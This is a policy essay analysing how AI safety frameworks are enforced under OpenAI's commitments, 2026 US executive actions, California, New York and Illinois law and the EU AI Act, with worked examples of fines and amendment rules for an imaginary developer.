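OpenAI reused much of the wording of its voluntary framework's thresholds in its legal framework. The two upper tiers for biological weapons, for example, use almost the same language as "High" and "Critical" in the voluntary framework. But OpenAI left out the specific consequences, such as the halt triggered when a model reaches "Critical". In the legal framework, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not say that it will stop if the risk is unacceptable.

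OpenAI's legal document covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary framework and includes much smaller disasters. In it, OpenAI also promises to reassess the framework every year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But these additions mostly require OpenAI to assess and explain, while the promises that could force it to stop work or withhold a model from its own staff are in the voluntary framework.

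That difference matters in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for any model with "High" cyber capability, and mentions long-range autonomy separately, in its description of the risk. OpenAI reads the two passages together, so that the safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy. Its critics read the list as requiring them for every model with "High" cyber capability. According to Nolan, OpenAI also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

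Less than four months after that release, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it named as its framework under California law and which does not include the disputed requirement. If OpenAI released a similar model without those safeguards now, a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that the release broke the company's legal framework. The timing does not show that this was OpenAI's motive, since the document also had to suit the EU's code and leaves out many other details.

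### The incentive to promise less

Liability gives companies a reason to write their frameworks cautiously, whether or not it explains these omissions. Suppose Larkfield is considering a promise to have an outside laboratory test every model before release. It expects the laboratory to be late for one release in ten, and it would lose $50 million in sales each time it waited for the results.

If the maximum fine is $1 million, Larkfield can make the promise, break it when the laboratory is late, and pay the fine. If the fine is $400 million, Larkfield will wait for the laboratory, and the promise will cost it an average of $5 million per release ($50 million ÷ 10). It can avoid that cost by writing instead that it "may seek outside testing where appropriate". Its lawyers will prefer this vague wording unless a definite promise earns Larkfield more than $5 million in trust or sales. A bigger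 fine therefore makes companies more likely to keep the promises they make, but it also gives them a stronger reason to make fewer.

Liability for misleading statements may have a similar effect. Senate Bill 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explanation of the law on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would respond by talking about catastrophic risk as little as possible. Large developers cannot stay silent altogether, because the law requires them to publish a framework and risk assessments. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. One benefit of the rule is that prosecutors can act if a company lies about following its voluntary promises.

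The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the law has not so far led companies to say less overall. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. This roughly fits companies' incentives, since a company can describe its process at length with little legal risk, while a numerical limit gives a prosecutor something definite to enforce.

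Setting a legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would reduce companies' incentive to promise little. If the government required outside testing in every framework, Larkfield could no longer escape the duty by rewording its own, and Marwick would bear the same cost. Larkfield would still have a reason to promise nothing beyond the minimum, so the effect would depend heavily on how demanding the government made that minimum.

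## What must a safety proposal specify before a government can enforce it?

A legislature that wants to set minimum content for safety frameworks has to write requirements that officials can apply to a particular company. Many proposals name a goal, such as outside testing, without specifying who would order the tests, who would pay for them and what would happen to a developer that failed. An enforcement roadmap sets out who must do what, which authority checks it, what powers, staff and deadlines that authority has, and what happens after a breach.

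### What drafting reveals

The case for roadmaps comes largely from people who have tried to write bills. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, drafted model legislation for a new federal office that would enforce AI safety rules. People kept asking its staff which Cabinet department would run the office, so they studied the structure of the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, seemed suitable, but it is not a regulator, and NIST employees told CAIP that the agency did not want an enforcement role. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

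Academics seldom write about what an agency is willing to do, so a researcher could read widely on AI governance without learning this. CAIP learned it because its bill had to name an agency.

Drafting also saves legislators time. A congressional office can start negotiating a bill's wording as soon as it receives one, but if it receives a list of options, it has to do the policy work first and will often turn to something easier. Advocates in other fields keep model bills ready for when an accident or scandal makes action possible. CAIP's own proposals were not always this complete. It wanted developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance but never settled how large the minimum should be, how much of a loss the developer should bear or which harms a policy could exclude, so senators who liked the idea would have had no finished proposal to vote on.

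*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a simple method for finding gaps in a proposal. It examines how each proposal answers four questions: why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. A proposal with a goal but no means of reaching it is "merely an aspiration". The answers must also be compatible, so whoever governs must be able to use the tools the proposal provides. Giving NIST the power to fine companies, for example, would fail that test.

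Narayanan and colleagues applied their questions to five proposals, including the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should come. This gap in the proposals is a serious problem for enforcement, because it is hard to find a company in breach of a duty that has no date.

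Another review, written shortly before Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, measured how often governance documents provide for enforcement. The reviewer scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how well they covered each of several risks. A score of 0 meant the document didn't mention the risk, and 3 meant it had specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. About 2 percent of the scores were 3s, almost all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

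That figure makes enforcement look rarer than it is. Many of the documents were voluntary, so they had no penalties by design. The reviewer also counted missing coverage of risks that a document was never meant to address, such as unemployment in a company's policy on catastrophic risk. It is fairer to count only the roughly 12 percent of cells with specific provisions, about one in six of which also had enforcement. One person chose the documents and assigned the scores, and a score of 3 means only that the document provides for a penalty or an overseer.

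### Turning a principle into a rule

No official could enforce the rule "Developers must not release dangerous models without adequate safeguards." Almost anyone could support it, but a company and a prosecutor could disagree about what nearly every word means. The table turns it into a rule about one danger, help with biological weapons. The test for which companies it covers is adapted from California's law, and the other details are invented.

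| Part of the roadmap | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Covered parties | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue last year |
| Testable duty | Before giving outsiders access to a new model, the company sends it to an approved laboratory. If the model, with its safeguards off, beats the median expert on 100 secret problems about pathogens, ten testers spend 50 hours each attacking the safeguards. The company may release the model only if they obtain correct answers to no more than two problems. |
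| Responsible authority | A new office in the Commerce Department, which also approves the laboratories |
| Access to information | The office receives the full results and the tested model, and may inspect records and interview staff |
| Staff and money | 20 examiners, with a budget that covers their salaries, computing and legal costs |
| Deadlines | The company submits the results 30 days before release; if the office does not object in that time, the release may go ahead |
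| Sanctions | A fine of up to $400 million and an order to withdraw the model |
| Appeal | A court hears the company's challenge within 14 days; the model stays off the market until it rules |
| Updating | The office reviews the problems and pass marks every year and invites public comment on changes for 60 days |

If a proposal doesn't define whom it covers, a university group that adapts someone else's model can't tell whether the rule applies to it. The draft counts affiliates because Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, could otherwise avoid the rule by moving its model into a subsidiary with no revenue. The definition is still crude, because it excludes a company that trains an equally dangerous model more efficiently.

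Without a testable duty, Larkfield and the office would argue about what "dangerous" and "adequate" mean after the model was public. Even "release" needs a definition, as the dispute over Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. The draft counts any access for outsiders as a release.

If a safety rule does not say which agency enforces it, each agency could assume that another is responsible. If it names an agency that does not want the job, as NIST did not, years might pass without an enforcement case.

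The office needs access to information in part because Larkfield might cheat. Suppose Larkfield sends the laboratory a version with strict filters, then releases one with looser filters because customers have complained. Its paperwork would be in order, so the office could discover the switch only by comparing the released model with the tested one.

The workload should determine the number of examiners. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. If each review takes 30 days, an average of two are in progress at any time (6 × 30 ÷ 90). With five examiners on each review, ten are busy, and an office of 20 has another ten for busier months, investigations and court cases. If each review took 90 days, six would be in progress, requiring 30 examiners. An office with a staff of four would have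 to approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

If a proposal gives the office a deadline for deciding, it must also specify what happens when the office misses it. Under the draft, the model is then approved, so an understaffed office would let dangerous models through. If the model were refused instead, the same office could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Legislators who took the danger seriously might well prefer refusal, but they would then have a stronger reason to pay for enough examiners.

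The fine is $400 million, as in the earlier example. If Larkfield is certain to have to pay it, the fine outweighs what the company could gain by releasing the model without safeguards. The office can also order the model withdrawn.

That is a great deal of power, and an appeal protects Larkfield if the laboratory makes a mistake or an official has a grudge. The provision for updating the test is needed because the secret problems may leak, or every new model may beat the experts within two years. If the legislature alone could replace the test, the office would have to keep enforcing it even after it stopped measuring the danger.

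The finished rule is much narrower than the original sentence. It does not cover cyberattacks, a model escaping its developer's control, or models that Larkfield uses only internally. A drafter who wanted to include these would need more tests, and no agreed test exists for loss of control. The original sentence was easy to support partly because it left this problem out.

### Objections to early detail

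Most policy ideas should probably never become bills. Some turn out to be impractical or harmful. Compulsory insurance, for example, might make developers less careful because an insurer would share their losses. Drafting every idea would waste scarce legal skill. Supporters of roadmaps accept that a field should produce several times more ideas than drafts, but they object to spending several times more effort on proposing ideas than on drafting the best ones. Drafting also helps filter ideas, because a group that cannot write the clause on minimum cover has found a problem with its insurance scheme.

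Early detail can also lock in mistakes, as critics of codification fear. Narayanan and colleagues suggest investing first in conditions that many proposals depend on while the right rules are uncertain. Most of the five proposals they studied depended on skilled staff, for instance, but the five did not agree on which techniques reduce risk best. That supports hiring examiners early and keeping the details of tests out of the statute, but it is not a reason to omit the authority, its powers or the right of appeal, which need not change each time developers invent a better test. California's officials have been working through such questions since Senate Bill 53 took effect.

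The political objection, that detailed rules lose support, is harder to answer. Each row of the draft rule gives somebody a reason to oppose it, while broad principles attract people who would disagree about details. Sixteen companies from several countries probably would not have signed the Seoul commitments if the text had included fixed thresholds and fines.

Vagueness does not always keep a coalition together. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order creating a voluntary review of new models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on industry fears that voluntary review would lead to licensing. The draft order had expressly ruled out licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein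 argue that refusing to write considered rules now makes "indiscriminate and panicked" ones more likely later. Events the following month gave some support to that warning.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, and cites no statute that would let the government block a model. It instructs federal agencies and imposes no duty on developers.

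The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days (the cancelled draft had allowed for 90) before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

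The order specifies authorities and deadlines for agencies but almost nothing for companies, and it includes no sanction for a developer that does not participate. Section 3(c) rules out reading the review provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. The order provides no new money and creates no rights enforceable against the government. Its test measures what a model can do, which is closer to the real danger than a count of training operations, but developers cannot apply the test themselves because it is classified.

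In August the White House reviewed the resulting framework with the companies and decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, and the draft rule above depends on it, but if the procedure is secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike.

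### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

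Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

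Both grounds were open to challenge, mainly because answering a foreign user's question may not export anything. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, though the essay finds that argument weak under existing rules. The second ground also fitted badly because the regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

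In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. He wrote this before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

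The facts were disputed too. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. There was no published standard for deciding whether a bypass of this kind justified a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

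On 26 June Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, and within days it lifted all the controls. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The episode shows that officials can act quickly without a roadmap. They had a powerful sanction, but Anthropic learned what it had to do through private negotiation.

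At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said none had to. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models, according to S&P Global (2026).

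Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but issued no formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the limited preview as the best route to a wider release within weeks, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default.

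The wider release came on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited the June order and said the timing was entirely up to the companies. The administration therefore claimed no legal power over GPT-5.6. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it received the request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's models off the market. A company in that position cannot appeal, because officially there is no government decision.

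### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to bring in an independent external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

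The accord has no statutory basis and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and the text leaves open whether its measures should become law "over time". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor to check weak controls and still comply.

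Without a statute, companies that want to cooperate may also face legal problems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Congress could authorise such meetings and set limits on them. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's ideas as part of a much fuller plan.

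The accord has since gained some of the missing parts. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor on time. If it has not, the government can complain publicly, but the accord gives it no power to make the company appoint one.

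## What do current laws require when a framework is changed or broken?

California, New York and Illinois all let a large AI developer weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European Union also lets a developer rewrite its framework without permission. But EU law separately requires the developer to reduce the risks from its most advanced models, and rewriting the framework does not change that duty.

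The three state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the original text with California's. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Illinois details here come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed version.

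The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue last year | Same test, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same test | Providers of models with systemic risk, generally those above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
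| Duty to publish | Framework on the company's website | Same | Same | Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Duty to comply | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly compliance audit | Signatories must implement their frameworks; the Act requires all covered providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Test of adequacy | None | None | None | Framework must be at least "state-of-the-art"; signatories assess its adequacy at least yearly |
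| Rules on amendment | Publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days | Same | Same | Record how and why for every update; give it to the AI Office within five business days |
| Enforcing authority | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
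| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

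### California's law, step by step

The first step is the framework itself, which must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. It must also say how the company will revise the framework, so a company can limit its own power to make changes. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, writes that its board must approve every change. If a vice-president then makes one alone, Larkfield has broken its framework even if it publishes the change on time. If the framework says only that management will update the document as needed, almost no way of making a change would break it.

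The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may decide that no update is appropriate, and the law does not require it to publish the review.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outsiders were involved and what else the company did to follow its framework. A prosecutor can compare this account of the company's conduct with its promises. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another "reasonable schedule". It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

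A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law does not specify what the justification must contain. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. The law has no rule for counting violations. If Larkfield skips a promised test and then releases the model to customers for 90 days, that could be one violation or 90.

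Senate Bill 53 does not create inspectors, require audits or provide for withdrawing a model from sale. If a company's own reports don't reveal a breach, the Attorney General will probably learn of it from an employee. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees who notice the same problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

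### May a company lawfully weaken its framework?

California law allows a company to replace its framework with a less protective one, and it gives no official the power to reject the company's justification for being unpersuasive. Saying that competitors do not take a particular safety measure would count as a justification for dropping it.

A company's freedom to amend its framework still has limits. The new version must address all ten topics, and the company must follow any amendment procedure it wrote for itself. A later change also should not excuse an earlier breach, because the law penalises failure to comply and nothing in it makes amendments retroactive. If Larkfield releases a model on Thursday in breach of its framework and softens the framework the following Monday, the Attorney General can still sue over the release.

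The justification must also be honest, though the law does not require the reason to be a good one. Suppose Larkfield deletes a security promise because the work is running late, but writes that new research has shown the measure to be unnecessary. That would probably be a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits. If Larkfield instead wrote that the work was late and it did not want to delay the release, it would comply.

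The 30-day period may also let a developer act on a change before publishing it. In the earlier example, Larkfield softened its promise to secure its weights on a Monday and released the model that Thursday. It would then have until 27 days after the release to tell the public about the change. A prosecutor might argue that the release was a breach because the version on Larkfield's website remained its framework until a new one replaced it. Larkfield could reply that the 30 days begin once a developer "makes" a modification, which implies that a change can take effect before the developer publishes it. Larkfield's reading fits the wording better, though a court might not accept it.

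The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material. If it decides that a change is not material, it does not have to justify the change. It must still keep its framework on its website, so a reader could compare the old and new versions and complain.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York originally planned penalties ten times as large, with maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's rule on changing a framework is the same as California's, including for changes that weaken the framework.

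The main difference is that New York is setting up an office to administer its law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. They also need its agreement to use an alternative schedule for reports on internal use, whereas a Californian developer can choose its own. The office can also make rules, and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It could perhaps ask for notice of amendments too. But the additional requirements that the law mentions concern reporting and publication, so the office would have a weak basis for demanding particular safeguards or rejecting a looser framework.

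From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. This is closer to registration than licensing, since the office has no stated power to turn a company away because its models are dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of any unpaid share of the costs. The public gets a list of the companies that have filed, which California does not provide.

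Illinois's law is the first American state AI law to require an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's main requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The company may pay for the audit, but no payment may depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law and anything else the audit reasonably requires. The auditor must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

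These powers would help if Larkfield claimed to have run a test it had skipped. In California, officials might never find out, but an auditor in Illinois could ask for the test records. An audit would help much less with the Monday amendment. The auditor would compare Thursday's release with the softened promise, check that Larkfield published its justification on time, and find that the company had complied, with no duty to say whether the weights are safe.

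The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact their copy for the same reasons it may redact its public documents. If the important evidence is a trade secret, officials may have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

### Changing a framework in the European Union

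Larkfield's amendment would help it much less in Europe. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, and to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). If Larkfield protected its weights poorly, changing its framework would not fix that, and the Commission could still pursue it under the Act, whatever the framework promised.

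The code also requires more of the framework itself. A signatory must set out tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards needed for each tier, and justify its criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Before placing a model on the market, it must carry out a full assessment and determine that the risks are acceptable.

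When a signatory updates its framework, it must write a changelog explaining how and why, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. This applies to every update, so a company cannot avoid explaining a change by calling it immaterial. If Larkfield confirmed its change on Monday, the AI Office would have the text by the following Monday, four days after the release. That is much sooner than in California but still too late to prevent the release. The code also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. Under a strict reading, this might cover a change made in those two weeks, but the rule appears in the passage on creating a framework and is not repeated in the passage on updates.

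Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Each assessment must consider whether the framework is adequate, including for the year ahead, and whether the company has followed it. Signatories must record any breaches and the reasons for them, and plan how to fix anything that might lead to further breaches. None of the three states requires a company to assess whether its framework is adequate.

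The code does not give the AI Office power to veto an update, and a company can use the new version without waiting for a reply. The Office could still object that the framework is no longer state-of-the-art and therefore no longer meets the code. It can then ask for information, test the model or move towards a formal demand. The meaning of "state-of-the-art" is open to argument, particularly when only a few companies do comparable work, but the term gives officials a standard beyond the company's own preferences.

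The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) confirms that a signatory can leave the code at any time. It would then have to show in another way that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. It could also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Larkfield could therefore avoid the code's amendment rules by withdrawing, but it would still have to secure its model weights.

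### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. A recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, had postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's authority over a company can depend on which of its models is in question.

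Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with certain obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed procedures in July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including all the access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal how officials tested the model. In an urgent case,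 the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest. It could therefore stop Larkfield's release if it learned of the problem in time.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but a company that sent its framework to the AI Office a week late would breach the code without necessarily infringing the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take into account a company's commitments under a code of practice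 when setting any fine.

The July regulation also mentions commitments that the Commission has made binding by decision. If a company breaks one, the Commission can reopen a closed case. A company cannot release itself from such a commitment by publishing a new version, as it can from a promise in a framework.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office expects to intensify these dialogues and hold its formal powers in reserve. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code and were already holding such dialogues with the Office before August. An official may well be able to talk a company out of a bad amendment more quickly than a court could reverse it. The public would find it hard to judge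 whether this was happening, since a successful dialogue doesn't have to produce a published decision.

### What a fine is worth

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.14 million an hour, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly 53 minutes of its revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

A company that cares only about money will multiply the fine by its chance of having to pay. The table assumes that the authority imposes the maximum fine whenever it catches a breach, which tends to overstate how strongly each law deters breaches.

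| Chance of paying | $1 million cap (first state violation) | $3 million cap (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 3 percent of turnover (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $75 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $300 million |

Each figure is also the largest gain that the fine would deter. In an earlier example, Larkfield stood to lose $50 million in sales whenever it waited for an outside laboratory, which is far more than any single state penalty. If Larkfield has $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. That would deter it from skipping the tests as long as the chance of paying was above one in six ($50 million ÷ $300 million). If releasing early was worth $200 million, as it was when Marwick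 waited, the chance would have to be above two in three.

A court could increase the total penalty under California's law by counting the conduct as many violations. To match a $50 million gain, it would have to find 50 violations if Larkfield was sure to be caught, or 200 if the chance of being caught was one in four. The states could also each sue over the same conduct, but three maximum penalties for a first violation would total only $3 million.

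The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, but with a delay, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue tripled from $10 billion to $30 billion in a year, its maximum fine would still be $300 million, or 1 percent of its current revenue.

For a large company, losing access to the market could cost more than the fine. Suppose a fifth of the developer's revenue, $2 billion a year, comes from the EU and depends on a single model. Withdrawing that model would cost about $38 million a week, and the total would exceed the maximum fine after eight weeks. None of the three state laws includes a comparable power to withdraw a model for breach of a framework.

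Companies have other reasons to obey. An official finding that a developer broke its safety promises could alarm customers, investors and its own staff, and a lawsuit might reveal embarrassing documents. The state laws rely heavily on these pressures, which work best when a company has done something embarrassing. A lawful amendment with a plausible justification may not embarrass the company.

### Models below the computing threshold

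A law's penalties matter only if the law covers the model. All three states set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, so some of the world's most capable models may fall outside most of their rules. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

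Anthropic is still likely to be covered. A company becomes a frontier developer in California once it has trained, or begun training, a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law. But most duties apply to individual frontier models. Suppose Larkfield has one model above the threshold and releases another trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. The table shows which duties would apply to the smaller model, assuming Larkfield has signed the EU code and all the laws are in force.

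| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the model in the framework | No | No | No | Yes |
| Report on its risks at release | No | No | No | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Report serious incidents | Encouraged | No | Encouraged | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who warn that it could cause a catastrophe | Yes | No provision in the Act | Not under the Act, unless they report a violation | The AI Office runs a confidential channel for reporting violations |

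California's whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of its law because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, not only those above the threshold. Illinois copied many of the protections but kept the narrower definition. Larkfield would also remain liable in all three states for false statements about whether it follows its framework. If its framework expressly covered all its models, a prosecutor could argue that Larkfield had to keep the framework's promises for the smaller model too. Larkfield would reply that the law defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines by reference to frontier models.

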